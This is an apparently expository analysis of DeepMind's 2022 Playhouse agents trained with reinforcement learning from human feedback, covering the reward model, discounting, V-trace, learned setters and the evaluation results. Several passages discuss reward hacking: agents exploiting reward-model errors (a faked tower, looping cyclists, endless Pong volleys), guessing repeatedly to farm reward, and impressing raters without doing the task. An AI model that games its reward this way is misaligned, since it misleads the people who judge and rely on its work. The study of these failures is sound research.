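The team showed how the trained model scored held-out episodes from the validation set. In one, the setter asked the agent to make a row of yellow fruits. The model's utility rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and when it placed the fruit on the floor, and a rater had marked both moments as positive. It fell when the agent grabbed a red fruit, which the rater had marked as negative.

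The red fruit is the most informative part of this example, because a much simpler model could have handled the rest. If most marks are positive, a utility that rises steadily with time puts most pairs in the right order, even if it ignores the task. *TimeRewarder* (2025) deliberately uses time to train a reward model on expert videos. The model learns to predict the relative progress between two frames, assuming that later frames are closer to the goal. Liang and colleagues point out that labels of this kind leave out achievements that are later lost. When they tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, the scores within a run followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

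The IBT model has two protections against this. Negative marks penalise a rise in utility when the solver makes a mistake, and the rule for unmarked stretches penalises a rise when nothing happens. The drop in utility at the red fruit suggests that these protections worked in at least one episode.

The team also tested how the model scored answers to questions. They took an episode in which the agent had answered correctly, replaced its answers with wrong ones and ran the model again on the same images. The model gave the correct answers positive rewards and the wrong ones negative rewards. Because only the words had changed, they must have caused the difference in reward.

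The model also gave less negative rewards to wrong but plausible answers than to incoherent ones, although raters were told to mark both as negative. The difference probably reflects the model's confidence. An answer like "blue" to a question about colour is often right in the training data, so the model can't confidently predict that it is wrong, while an unrelated remark is almost always wrong, especially after training on shuffled replies. If raters had marked similar answers negative 80% of the time, the best-fitting fall in utility would be about 1.4, compared with 4.6 at 99%.

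This graded penalty may help during training, because an agent that gives incoherent answers is penalized less when it starts giving sensible wrong ones. The grading doesn't show that the model has learned how bad each answer is, since a confident wrong answer could mislead a setter more than obvious nonsense.

All of this evidence comes from a few episodes that the team chose to illustrate the model, and the main text gives no accuracy on held-out marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model trained on comparisons by checking how often it predicts held-out preferences, whether its probabilities are well calibrated, and how well a system trained with it behaves. Of these, the team reported only its agents' behaviour.

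The team could easily have run the other two tests with its data. It could have counted how often the utility moved in the marked direction between pairs of moments in validation episodes, separately for positive and negative marks, because if 80% of the marks were positive, a utility that always rose would agree with 80% of them. To check calibration, it could have collected the pairs for which the model gave the later moment a 70% probability and seen whether raters preferred that moment 70% of the time. Without a measure of how often raters agreed with one another, though, it would be hard to know what accuracy to expect.

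*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) reports the nearest published figures, which are for two other DeepMind models built to predict raters' verdicts on continuations from the Standardised Test Suite. One used the Playhouse agents' architecture and judged each frame in turn, counting an episode as a success if any frame looked successful. The other processed 32 frames from the whole episode together. On episodes that neither had trained on, the frame-by-frame model had a balanced accuracy of 71.7% and the whole-episode model 80.6%. On episodes from new agents, the figures were 70.4% and 85.4%, while people scored around 88%.

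This suggests that the Playhouse network is worse at judging success without the whole episode, but the rule for combining frames may explain much of the difference. If each frame of a failed episode had a 0.1% chance of looking like a success, and these errors were independent, a failed episode of 300 frames would be judged a success 26% of the time. The IBT model learned from marks instead of verdicts and has no such rule, so its accuracy could be higher or lower than these figures.

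### Predicting the marks directly

The team also tried the more obvious approach of training a network to predict the marks. This autoregressive reward model had the same body, starting weights, extra losses and false examples as the IBT model, and only its last part was different. At every step, it estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. During training, it also received the rater's actual mark from the previous step, and the loss was −ln of the probability it gave to the current mark.

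When the team trained an agent with this model, no rater was marking the episode, so the model received its own previous output in place of a rater's marks. At each step it sampled a mark from its predicted probabilities. The agent got a reward of 1 for a positive mark, −1 for a negative mark and 0 for none.

The team tested agents trained this way on the programmed task of putting one object next to another and on the Standardised Test Suite. These agents did better than agents trained by cloning alone, but significantly worse than agents trained with the IBT model. This suggests that the marks were useful even without the IBT loss, and that the IBT loss was a better way to learn from them.

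The paper does not explain why the IBT model did better, but one of several plausible reasons is that raters do not always click at exactly the same point in an event. Each of the network's steps lasts about a quarter of a second. If clicks on similar events are spread evenly over ten steps, or 2.7 seconds, the best prediction at each step is only a 10% chance of a click. The IBT loss is much less sensitive to this variation because it compares two moments. If one is five seconds before the event and the other five seconds after it, the preference between them is the same wherever in those 2.7 seconds the rater clicked.

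The rarity of marks may matter too. About 99% of steps are unmarked, so a model trained to predict marks at each step would get most of its training signal from those steps. Under the IBT rules, a single mark in the middle of an otherwise unmarked episode gives a preference for about half of all pairs of steps. These pairs are far from independent, but together they train the network to distinguish the two halves of the episode.

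Random rewards also slow learning. If the autoregressive model estimates that a rater would mark a certain grasp as progress 70% of the time, identical grasps will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0. The IBT model always gives the same reward for the same history.

Finally, the autoregressive model may learn habits of the raters that have nothing to do with the solver. For example, raters rarely mark the same event twice, so a mark at one step makes a mark at the next step unlikely. Knowing the previous mark helps the model predict this during training. When the model instead relies on marks it sampled itself, one false mark can distort later predictions, much as a cloned agent's mistakes compound once it leaves the situations in the human demonstrations.

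In principle, the autoregressive model has an advantage because its rewards have a fixed size. An agent gets the same credit for every positive mark, while the IBT model's steps vary with its confidence. The autoregressive model still performed worse in the team's tests, but the comparison is not conclusive. The team described the autoregressive experiments as preliminary and had probably spent more effort tuning the IBT model.

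## Training agents against the reward model

The reward model replaced the raters, but the agent still needed someone to set it tasks, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of play. In 2022, each update to the agent's network used 96 50-step stretches of its own behaviour, or about 21 minutes of play at 3.75 steps a second. With cloning, the agent had stopped improving on the programmed task of putting one object next to another after about 700,000 updates. A reinforcement learning run of that length would use about 28 years of play, nearly ten times the 2.94 years of two-person recordings that the team had gathered in the Playhouse by 2021. The next version of the agent would need the same amount again.

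### Replaying the setter

The team considered ways to do without a live setter. One was to collect a huge archive of people playing with agents and train on it offline, as Cabi and colleagues had done with their robot arm. Another was to train a network to play the setter, which the team tried on a small scale. Its main method was setter-replay, already used in 2020, in which the program repeats a human setter's recorded actions in the rebuilt house while the agent acts freely. Computers can run thousands of these episodes at once. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* had described the method as helpful but not crucial, whereas the 2022 agents depended on it.

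A replayed setter cannot react, so an agent that asks which ball the setter means gets no answer. Raters had marked good clarifying questions as progress, so the reward model would probably reward the question, but the agent would never learn to use an answer. The setter's timing is also fixed, because the person in the original recording decided when to make the next request by watching the original solver. An agent slower than that solver will get the next request before it has finished, and "now put it back" makes no sense if the agent never picked anything up. The team did not report how often this happened.

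The agent can also practise only the recorded tasks, each in the house where it was set. This matters less when the recordings contain hundreds of thousands of requests, but the agent could still learn tricks that work only in those episodes. To check, the team compared the average reward per episode on training episodes and held-out episodes. The two were similar throughout training, so the agent had not simply memorised its training episodes.

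### Rewarding changes in utility

The reward model gives a utility U for everything the solver has seen and read up to a given moment, which the team writes as x_t. The agent's reward for a step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_(t+1)) − U(x_t)

When the rewards for an episode are added up, every utility between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, leaving

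r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1) = U(x_T) − U(x_0)

In the earlier tissue roll example, the utility was 0 before the solver picked up the roll, 1.2 while it carried the roll, 2.0 in the bathroom and 1.5 after it dropped the roll. The rewards were +1.2, +0.8 and −0.5, and they added up to 1.5, the difference between the last utility and the first.

Rewarding changes guards against agents that repeat a loop to keep collecting reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to rewards that are not differences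 of a potential, a number attached to each situation. If the reward is a difference, the cyclist loses as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back. Similarly, a Playhouse agent that picks up a duck, drops it and picks it up again should end with the same total as one that picked it up once.

This holds only if the utility returns to the same level each time, which the IBT model does not guarantee. The utility depends on the whole history, and a solver that has dropped the duck and picked it up again has a different history from one that never dropped it. The size of each step also depends on how consistently raters mark that kind of event. If they marked picking up the duck as progress 99% of the time, but putting it down as regress only 80% of the time, the best-fitting steps would be +4.6 and −1.4. Each round of putting it down and picking it up would add 3.2 to the utility.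 Training would not correct this, because the program skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The team reported no agent that learned such a loop.

### How far ahead the agent looks

So far, the sums have treated all rewards equally. The team actually discounted later rewards by a factor γ of 0.96 per step, so the algorithm maximises r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) and so on. This sum is called the return. With discounting, the utilities no longer cancel completely. U(x_(t+1)) appears with weight +1 from the first reward and −γ from the second, which leaves 1 − γ. The next utility is left with γ − γ², or γ(1 − γ), and so on. Collecting the terms gives

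return = (1 − γ) × [U(x_(t+1)) + γU(x_(t+2)) + γ²U(x_(t+3)) + …] − U(x_t)

The weights on the future utilities add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the future utilities, minus the present utility. The formula still works if the episode ends, as long as the final utility is counted as lasting forever. The agent therefore learns to raise the utility soon and keep it high. With discounting, dropping the duck and picking it up again slightly lowers the return when the utility comes back to the same level, because the temporary drop lowers the average.

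Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for a slightly different reward, γU(x_(t+1)) − U(x_t). Klassen shows that adding a reward of this form to an existing one leaves the best policies unchanged, but the Playhouse agents had no other reward to add it to. On its own, the discounted version would cancel almost completely, leaving a return of about −U(x_t) whatever the agent did, so the agent would have nothing to learn. The team's version omits the γ, which gives the agent a reason to prefer one action to another.

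The formula also means that the agent gives most weight to the next few seconds. With γ at 0.96, the agent's horizon is usually calculated as 1/(1 − 0.96), or 25 steps. The 2022 agent chose eight sets of movement actions per observation, as MIA had, so a step should last as long as MIA's, and 25 steps take about 6.7 seconds. About 64% of the weight in the average falls within that time. In 2020, with a γ of 0.9 and 15 steps a second, the horizon was only two-thirds of a second. The paper does not do this calculation, which follows from its reward and its listed settings.

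In the 2021 recordings, people took 39 seconds per instruction on average. A quarter of instructions took less than 18 seconds, and a quarter more than 49. The table shows how much a reward counts after a given delay.

| Delay | Weight of the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 86% |
| 5 seconds | 47% |
| 10 seconds | 22% |
| 18 seconds | 6% |
| 39 seconds | 0.3% |
| 49 seconds | 0.06% |

Because of discounting, the reward for finishing an average instruction counts for almost nothing at the start. But raters also marked intermediate steps, so the agent can earn reward before the end. With about 3.5 marks per instruction, the marks are roughly 11 seconds apart, and a reward 11 seconds away still counts for about 18% of its full value. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to act quickly, even if raters give quick and slow attempts the same marks, because a rise in utility after 5 seconds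 is worth about twice as much to it as the same rise after 10.

### When a detour does not pay

The team had worried that agents would avoid necessary detours because raters mark them as regress. The discounted return can be used to estimate how serious this problem is.

Suppose a setter asks for a duck on a shelf that is full of books. The solver has to take a book down first, and raters usually count handling the wrong object as a mistake, so the utility falls by 1. Putting the duck on the shelf then raises it by 3, for a net gain of 2 without discounting. But if placing the duck takes 15 seconds, discounting reduces the gain of 3 to 10% of its value, or 0.3, which is less than the immediate loss of 1. With these numbers, taking the book down is worthwhile only if the agent can place the duck within about 7 seconds.

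The marks and the discount therefore reinforce each other. If raters had marked the removal of the book as progress, the agent would have been rewarded at once and would not have needed to look ahead. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy. A utility like that would rise as soon as the agent did something useful, however late the benefit came, so a horizon of a few seconds would do no harm. With a short horizon, the agent depends on the raters to look ahead, which they could do in the recording, though they did not always use what they saw.

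*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes collecting and modeling judgments over longer stretches of interaction, although the team expected this to make rewards scarce. Longer judgments would not be enough at the team's setting of γ. If the utility changed only when the solver completed a request, discounting would shrink the reward to 0.3% of its size at the start of an average instruction. The team would also have to raise γ to about 0.993 to get a horizon of 38 seconds. Longer horizons usually make learning noisier, because the return then includes chance events from many more steps. The paper lists only one value of γ, so it is unclear whether the team tried others.

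Imitation may reduce the problem, since the agent has learned to copy people, who clear shelves when they need to. But behavioral cloning does not teach the agent to clear shelves more often than people do, and reinforcement learning against a faulty utility would teach it to do so less often.

### Learning from old recordings of itself

The BC+RL agent, which the team trained by reinforcement learning, started with the weights of a cloned agent. The team added a value head, a small network that predicts the return from each moment. The training algorithm, V-trace, comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018). *IMPALA* describes a system for spreading reinforcement learning over many machines, in which computers called actors play episodes with a copy of the policy and send the recordings to a learner, which adjusts the network. In 2020, the DeepMind team ran up to 8,000 simulated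 rooms at once this way.

Because the learner keeps working while the actors play, it may have updated the policy several times before a recording arrives. The recording then shows what a slightly older agent did. V-trace corrects for this by weighting each action:

ρ = min(cap, π(a) / μ(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the current policy gives the action, and μ(a) is the probability that the older policy gave it. If the older policy grasped with probability 0.2 and the current one grasps with probability 0.1, the recordings contain such grasps twice as often as they should, so the algorithm halves the weight of each. The cap keeps a few unlikely actions from dominating an update, but it also makes the value head estimate the returns of a policy between the old one and the current one.

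The algorithm then changes the probability of the action in proportion to

ρ × [r_t + γv_(t+1) − V(x_t)]

V(x_t) is the return that the value head predicted before the action, and v_(t+1) is a corrected estimate of the return from the next moment. Suppose the agent is standing next to the duck and the value head predicts a return of 0.5. The agent grasps the duck, the utility rises by 1.2, and the estimated return from then on is 0.1. The bracket is 1.2 + 0.96 × 0.1 − 0.5, or about 0.8, so the algorithm makes the grasp more probable. If the value head had predicted 1.3, the bracket would be close to zero and the probability would hardly change. The bracket is the advantage that MacGlashan's group had found in human feedback, but here a network estimates it.

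Movement and language share the same rewards and value head. If the agent says "yes" while walking, and the answer raises the utility, the algorithm credits the walking as well as the word. Such errors should average out over many episodes, but they slow learning.

### Keeping imitation in the mix

The team did not stop imitation when reinforcement learning began. Each batch combined 96 stretches of setter-replay with 96 stretches of recordings of two people, and the team applied different losses to the two halves:

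| Loss | Data | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, movement | Recordings of two people | 1 |
| Cloning, language | Recordings of two people | 5 |
| Matching pictures with language | Recordings of two people | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, movement | Setter-replay | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, language | Setter-replay | 0.1 |
| Value head | Setter-replay | 1 |

Reinforcement learning has half the weight of cloning for movement and one-fiftieth for language. These weights suggest that the team kept the agent's language much closer to imitation than its movements, which may partly explain why its movements improved more. The weights do not measure how strongly each loss affects the network, because the losses differ in size and messages are rare.

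The paper does not explain why the team kept cloning, but it does describe a reward model as local, meaning that its judgments are useful only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen. Outside that range an agent can exploit the model's errors, as the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues did. Cloning pulls the agent back towards human behaviour, and so towards situations that the raters' marks covered. The Playhouse model's predicted reward rose steadily throughout training, but this alone shows only that the algorithm worked, since an agent exploiting the model's errors would produce the same curve. The team reported no comparison with an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, so it is unclear how much cloning helped.

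The team also tried a more direct restraint, a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's current policy and the cloned policy it started from. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers of language models often apply a similar penalty to every word the model writes, but the Playhouse team found that it needed the penalty for only one part of the policy, the output that decides when to speak. If the current policy speaks at a given step with probability p, and the cloned policy with probability q, the divergence is

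p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the cloned agent speaks with probability 0.01 at each step, or about once every 27 seconds. If training raised this to 0.1, or once every 2.7 seconds, the divergence would be 0.14, while lowering it to 0.0001, or about once every 44 minutes, would produce a divergence of only 0.009. The penalty, which the team gave a weight of 0.001, therefore discourages frequent speech much more than silence.

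The team did not say which of the two it was trying to prevent. Chatter seems plausible, because raters marked every utterance separately. An agent that keeps guessing the number of chairs will eventually guess correctly and earn a reward. Whether this strategy is worthwhile depends on how much utility the agent loses with each wrong guess, and the reward model penalised plausible wrong answers less than incoherent ones.

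### Letting an agent set the tasks

Setter-replay cannot make a new request or answer a question, but a trained setter could do both. In 2021, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* had described this as unexplored and explained why it might be difficult. When a program learns a game by playing against itself, the players have equal roles and the game has a score, whereas in the Playhouse the roles differ and, at the time, neither player had a reward.

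By 2022, the reward model could score the solver, so the team trained a setter by cloning the behaviour of the people who had set tasks, using the same network design as for the solver. It then froze the setter, so that it no longer learned, and let new solvers practise with it. A useful setter has to make requests that are coherent, varied, and possible in the house it is in. Training it beforehand avoids the wasted early episodes of 2020, when the setter learned alongside the solver.

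In live play, solvers trained with the learned setter did about as well as those trained with setter-replay, but they did significantly worse on the 162 hard scenarios of the Standardised Test Suite. The team suspected that the difficulty of the requests explained the gap, so it also tested both kinds of solver on the suite's original scenarios, which deliberately included easy ones. Both did equally well on those.

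This fits the team's explanation, since a setter that imitates typical requests will rarely make unusual ones. However, the two sets of scenarios differ in more than difficulty, so the result does not show which difference mattered. The original scenarios come from recordings of two people, and the hard ones from people playing with agents they had been told to challenge.

The team also did not test whether training with a learned setter, which can reply where a replayed one cannot, made solvers better at asking questions and using the answers. It reported overall success rates, but the test suite could not have measured this skill because its setter is silent. A frozen setter also cannot make its requests harder as the solver improves. Training the setter further would require some other reward, because the reward model scores only the solver.

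## What improved, and by how much

In 2022 the DeepMind team compared the BC+RL agent with a BC agent, which had only imitated people, on the tests the team had developed since 2020. The BC+RL agent did better on all of them. In live play it succeeded 89% of the time and usually finished sooner. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows most of the other results as bars and curves without printed values, so the exact size of many gains is uncertain.

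### Programmed tests

The modelled reward rose steadily during reinforcement learning on both training and held-out episodes. Because the algorithm trains the agent to increase this reward, the team needed tests that did not use the reward model to find out whether the agent had become better at its tasks.

One such test is the Position task, in which the agent has to put one named object next to another. Once cloning had stopped improving the success rate, the team continued training with either cloning alone or cloning plus reinforcement learning (BC+RL). The BC+RL agent reached about twice the success rate of the cloning-only agent, although it never received any reward from the program that checks the result.

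Both versions came out of the same phase of cloning, so the difference must come from the reinforcement learning. The raters' marks may not account for all of the improvement. An agent that practises in the simulator also meets the situations its own mistakes lead to, which recordings of people seldom show, and the 2020 agents had already improved through practice with a reward for looking human. But the quality of the reward clearly mattered, because agents trained with the autoregressive reward model had the same kind of practice and improved significantly less.

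The BC+RL agent, which had 71 million parameters, also beat the BC agent on each of the other five programmed tasks, and it beat a larger BC agent with 165 million parameters. With the recordings the team had, training on feedback therefore improved performance more than using a network more than twice as large.

### An agent trained on the programmed checks

The agent that the team trained directly on the six programmed checks did well on those tasks but poorly on recorded scenarios of requests that people had made up. The paper suggests that the agent could not generalise to the variety of things people ask for.

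The checks have errors, but their narrow coverage is probably the larger problem. An agent can earn the full reward by learning to respond to six kinds of templated sentence. It gets no reward for understanding a request to form a triangle out of books, or for asking a sensible question. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* had already described an extreme case, in which an agent designed to excel at one handling task at the expense of everything else could score highly on that task without being able to speak.

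The BC+RL agent had no incentive to specialise in these six tasks, so its gains on them are better evidence of general improvement than the gains of an agent that practised them.

One agent practised six tasks with a programmed reward, while the other used a learned reward to practise whatever setters had asked for. Because both the reward and the tasks differed, the comparison does not show that a learned reward is better than a programmed one for the same task. An agent trained against the reward model on the six templates alone might also have done badly with people. In practice the two differences go together, since nobody can write checks for hundreds of thousands of requests.

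### The hard scenarios

The team's main offline test used the 162 hard scenarios of the Standardised Test Suite, with ten continuations of each, or 1,620 per agent. Some requests need several steps, such as putting a paper roll in the bathtub and then lifting the soap. In others, the setter describes an object without naming it, as in "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object", which presumably means putting the hairdryer next to a chair. One setter asked the agent to eat two fruits, but the controls include no way of eating, so raters had to decide for themselves what would count as success.

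Raters scored the BC+RL agent significantly higher than the BC agent of the same size, and higher than the one with 165 million parameters.

Two features of the suite probably favour the BC+RL agent. Only about a quarter of the printed requests are questions, compared with 10 of the 25 prompts for setters in ordinary play. Reinforcement learning helped more with instructions than with questions. The scenarios also come from episodes in which setters tried to think of requests the agent would fail. The agents used in data collection had learned by imitation, so setters were probably aiming at the weaknesses of BC agents. An agent with different weaknesses would have an advantage on such a test even if it were no better overall.

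The team also plotted the percentage of scenarios that each agent had completed after a given time. The BC+RL agent completed more scenarios and, according to the team, needed less time. This kind of curve mixes speed with success rate. If two agents take equally long over the tasks they complete, but one completes 80% of scenarios and the other 60%, the first will be ahead at every moment. Comparing the agents' times on scenarios that both completed would separate the two effects.

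We would expect the training to make the agent somewhat faster. The discount makes an early rise in utility worth more than a late one, whereas cloning teaches the agent to work at the pace of the people in the recordings. DeepMind says publicly that imitation-based agents don't reliably take shortcuts.

### Live play

In the final test, people gave the agents tasks in five-minute episodes, averaging 3.5 requests per episode, and judged the results. The BC+RL agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the BC agent, and finished sooner, particularly when following instructions.

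The paper gives the agent's success rate as 93% of the human rate in two places and 92% in two others, and DeepMind's public account uses 92%. The difference is probably due to rounding. If the agent succeeded 89% of the time and people 96%, the ratio would be 92.7%. This ratio makes the agent look closer to people than it was. At these rates, the agent failed 11% of the time and people about 4%, so it failed nearly three times as often.

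The gap grows over a whole episode. According to the paper, setters gave a verdict "after each interaction", which could mean each request or each episode. It probably means each request, because the team also timed each request until the setter judged it complete. If so, and if failures are independent, the agent would get through 3.5 requests without a failure about 66% of the time, compared with 87% for people.

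The text gives no success rate for the BC agent in live play. Its predecessor, MIA, succeeded 70% to 75% of the time in 2021, according to the two figures in its paper. If the 2022 BC agent had done equally well, feedback would have closed about 70% of the gap between that agent and people. But the BC agent had a larger network than MIA, so it probably did better, in which case feedback closed a smaller share of the gap.

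Because setters tend to give weaker agents easier requests, the measured gain from feedback may be smaller than the real one. For the same reason, human solvers may have had harder tasks than the BC+RL agent, which would make the agent's performance look closer to human performance than it was. The test suite, which gives every agent the same requests, also showed a significant gain.

### Larger networks

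The team trained networks of four sizes to see whether reinforcement learning from feedback works better with larger networks. It varied the depth of the image network and the width of the other parts (the length of the lists of numbers that pass through them). The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so halving the width should reduce 71 million parameters to about a quarter, or 18 million, the size the team reports.

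| Parameters | Depth of the image network | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.25 times the standard | 0.25 times the standard |
| 18 million | 0.5 times | 0.5 times |
| 71 million | Standard | Standard |
| 165 million | 2 times | 1.5 times |

The team trained a separate BC agent, reward model and BC+RL agent at each size. They tested the agents on the test suite and on two programmed tasks, Position and naming the colour of an object. The BC+RL agent beat the BC agent at every size, and its scores rose with each increase in size.

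Researchers had often found that performance improves steadily with network size when networks learn from fixed data, but had rarely seen this in reinforcement learning with live practice. The team thought the difference was partly because the usual practice environments offer little variety. The Playhouse offers far more, and scores had not levelled off at 165 million parameters. The team tested only four sizes, too few to establish a mathematical law, and did not claim one.

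The team enlarged the reward model and the agent together, so the results do not show which increase in size helped. A larger reward model might score behaviour more accurately, and a larger agent might make better use of the same scores. Training a small agent against a large reward model, and vice versa, would have separated the two effects. This matters because only the agent has to keep up with a person in real time. The team's earlier agent with 165 million parameters was too slow for live play, but a large reward model only needs to run during training.

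### Smaller gains for words than for movements

Reinforcement learning improved movement much more than speech. In the scaling study, its advantage over behavioral cloning was larger for instructions than for questions, and the paper lists the weaker language gains among its open problems. The team suggests borrowing ideas from research on chat assistants but does not explain why language improved less.

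One likely cause is the low weight that the team gave to reinforcement learning for language, which kept the agent's speech close to imitation. Another is that answers depend heavily on perception. Suppose an agent shown a red lamp says "red" 60% of the time and "pink" 40% of the time. If the reward model correctly identifies the lamp as red, training will make the agent say "red" almost every time. But the agent will learn little if the reward model also confuses the two colors, because both answers will get similar rewards.

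Questions also give an agent fewer chances to earn or lose reward. An agent putting a book on a sofa makes many choices, and raters can mark several of them. For a question about the colour of the sofa, the reward depends mostly on one word. Looking in the right place before answering also matters, but raters may not mark it as progress.

The agent may have gained less in language because it already answered most questions correctly and had less room to improve, so the weaker gain does not mean that its answers were worse than its movements. Separate live success rates for questions and instructions would help to settle this, but the text does not give them. According to DeepMind's chart, people did better than the BC+RL agent at both.

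### Why the marks go out of date

A programmed score, such as points in a game, is correct however the agent plays. A reward model is reliable only near the behaviour that people have judged, so, according to the Playhouse paper, people have to judge more behaviour as training changes the agent. The paper contrasts this with image recognition, where researchers can label a set of pictures once and use it for many experiments.

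Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it increases highly rewarded behaviour, even when the reward is mistaken. Suppose that a cloned agent, when asked for a tower, holds one block above another without letting go in 1% of its attempts, and that the reward model mistakes this for a finished tower and gives it 3 points too many. On average, the model overrates the agent by 0.03 points per attempt, which a test on recordings of the cloned agent would hardly reveal. If the agent ends up holding the block in 40% of its attempts after training, the average error grows to 1.2 points, 40 times as large, even though the reward model has not changed.

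If raters then mark episodes of the new agent, they will see the trick many times and mark it as a failure. A reward model trained on these marks will stop rewarding the trick. The next agent may find another error, so the team may have to repeat the process, but each round removes the errors that the previous agent made common.

Christiano and colleagues collected judgments throughout training because agents trained only on early judgments had learned to play endless volleys in Pong. They also reduced the rate as training went on, so that once the agent had practised for twice as long, people were answering about half as many questions per unit of practice. The early judgments gave the reward model a good start, and the later ones trained it on new situations the agent reached.

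The Playhouse agent that scored 89% had no such updates. The agents that people played with in the marked episodes had been trained by imitation, so the reward model's training data included none trained by reinforcement learning. The agent still improved in the team's tests, which suggests that its behaviour had not moved too far from what raters had marked. The cloning loss probably helped to limit that change.

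### Two rounds of tower building

The team tested repeated feedback on a single task, building towers. People played 55,000 episodes with the BC agent, prompted to ask it for a tower, often made from particular objects or in a particular place. Raters marked the episodes, and the team used the marks to train a reward model, then used that model to train a BC+RL agent. People played another 66,000 episodes with this new agent. The team added these to the earlier episodes, updated the reward model and trained a second BC+RL agent.

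For the comparison, the team built a separate test suite from tower requests in its validation episodes. DeepMind's public account gives the success rates.

| Solver | New episodes before training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BC agent | None | 0.28 |
| BC+RL agent, round 1 | 55,000 | 0.57 |
| BC+RL agent, round 2 | 66,000 | 0.72 |
| People | None | 0.61 |

The two rounds cut the failure rate by similar proportions. The first reduced it by 40%, from 72% to 43%, and the second by 35%, to 28%. In percentage points, the gain fell from 29 in the first round to 15 in the second. Two rounds are too few to show where the improvement would stop.

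The team started each new agent from the cloned agent's weights instead of the previous round's. This throws away some progress but removes any bad habits the agent learned from the earlier reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found this combination of pooled data and fresh starts the most robust in simulations with language models.

The second round probably helped partly because a better agent produces more useful episodes. If the agents succeeded as often during data collection as in the test, with one attempt per episode, the first 55,000 episodes would contain about 15,000 successful towers and the next 66,000 about 38,000. The second reward model would then have been trained on many more successful towers, as well as on mistakes that only a better builder makes.

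However, the second reward model also had more than twice as many tower episodes as the first. The team did not train a comparison agent on 121,000 episodes that all came from the BC agent, so some or all of the second gain may have come from the larger amount of data. The team writes that more research is needed on how much data to collect and how to alternate collection with training.

The two rounds took a lot of human effort for a single kind of task. If every episode lasted five minutes, the play took about 10,000 hours, not counting the time spent marking it. The 121,000 episodes equal a third of the 364,690 that the team collected marks on for its general reward model. Feedback on towers might also help with rows and other arrangements, which would reduce the effort per task, but the team tested the new agents only on towers.

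The team also tried the method on a question-answering task, naming objects. The paper's sentence on the outcome is incomplete, but it mentions the generally smaller gains in question answering, so repeated feedback presumably helped less there.

### What "better than people" means here

The second tower agent scored 0.72, compared with 0.61 for people. The paper describes this as better than average human performance "according to narrow diagnostics". The result covers one timed task in a simulator with video game controls, and the human score is an average over paid players of varying skill.

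When the team reviewed human failures on the original test suite, a quarter came from players who had made no attempt. If the same were true of towers, about 10 percentage points of the human failure rate would come from people who did not try. If they had all tried and succeeded, people would have scored 0.71, the same as the agent. Clumsiness was also common, and the review mentions players who stacked objects without balancing them, so the objects fell off.

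An agent that always tries and rarely fumbles can therefore beat the average player without understanding the request any better. That would still be useful for tasks such as building a tower, and it fits DeepMind's aim of using reinforcement learning to surpass imitation. But *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* notes that experts can score close to 100% on the original suite, so the average player is a modest standard.

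### Missing checks

The team did not publish a curve comparing people's judgments with the modelled reward over the course of training. Such a curve would show whether people's judgments of the agent kept improving as the modelled reward rose, or peaked and then fell while the modelled reward kept rising. Researchers have since studied the second pattern, called over-optimisation, closely in language models.

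The team could have produced the curve by saving the agent at, say, ten points during training and running the test suite on each version. At roughly 30 hours of rating per agent, this would have taken about 300 hours, less than 1% of the 36,500 hours of video that raters had marked. The nearest substitute is the curve for the Position task, on which the BC+RL agent gained a large advantage over continued cloning. That curve covers only one skill, scored by a programmed check, so it could keep rising while the agent got worse at other skills, such as conversation.

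The agent might also have learned to impress raters without doing what the setter wanted. Raters watch from the solver's point of view, so they may miss an object that rolls away behind it, and a reward model trained on their judgments could make the same mistakes. The verdicts on the test suite would not reveal this, because they come from people watching the same kind of video. The other tests give some protection, because the programmed checks use the objects' positions in the simulator and the setter in live play sees the scene through a different avatar. The agent improved on those tests too, so the gain cannot come only from looking better to raters.

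Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because two agents trained in the same way can score differently and the paper does not report how many runs each result represents. Smaller differences are therefore less certain, but the gains on towers and on Position are probably too large to be due to chance, and the BC+RL agent also beat the BC agent at all four network sizes.

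Other researchers cannot check the results directly. DeepMind published videos of the agents with the paper but no code or data, and it had not released the Playhouse. To repeat the experiment, an outside group would need its own simulated house, players and raters, and none appears to have published a replication.

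## Comparison with human feedback for language models

The Playhouse paper came out in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT, the OpenAI assistant that made training on human feedback famous. Language model researchers had adopted this kind of training before the DeepMind team recommended it for its agents. OpenAI researchers had been training language models on human judgments since 2019, and in September 2020 they described a method in which a model first imitates people and then learns from their judgments. The DeepMind team recommended the same order of steps in December 2020.

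### The order of events

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started with GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. People chose the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score well on it. 5,000 choices were enough to make the text more cheerful or more descriptive, and using 20,000 made no clear difference. This fits the DeepMind team's later argument about behavioural priors, since GPT-2 could already write and the feedback only had to change its style.

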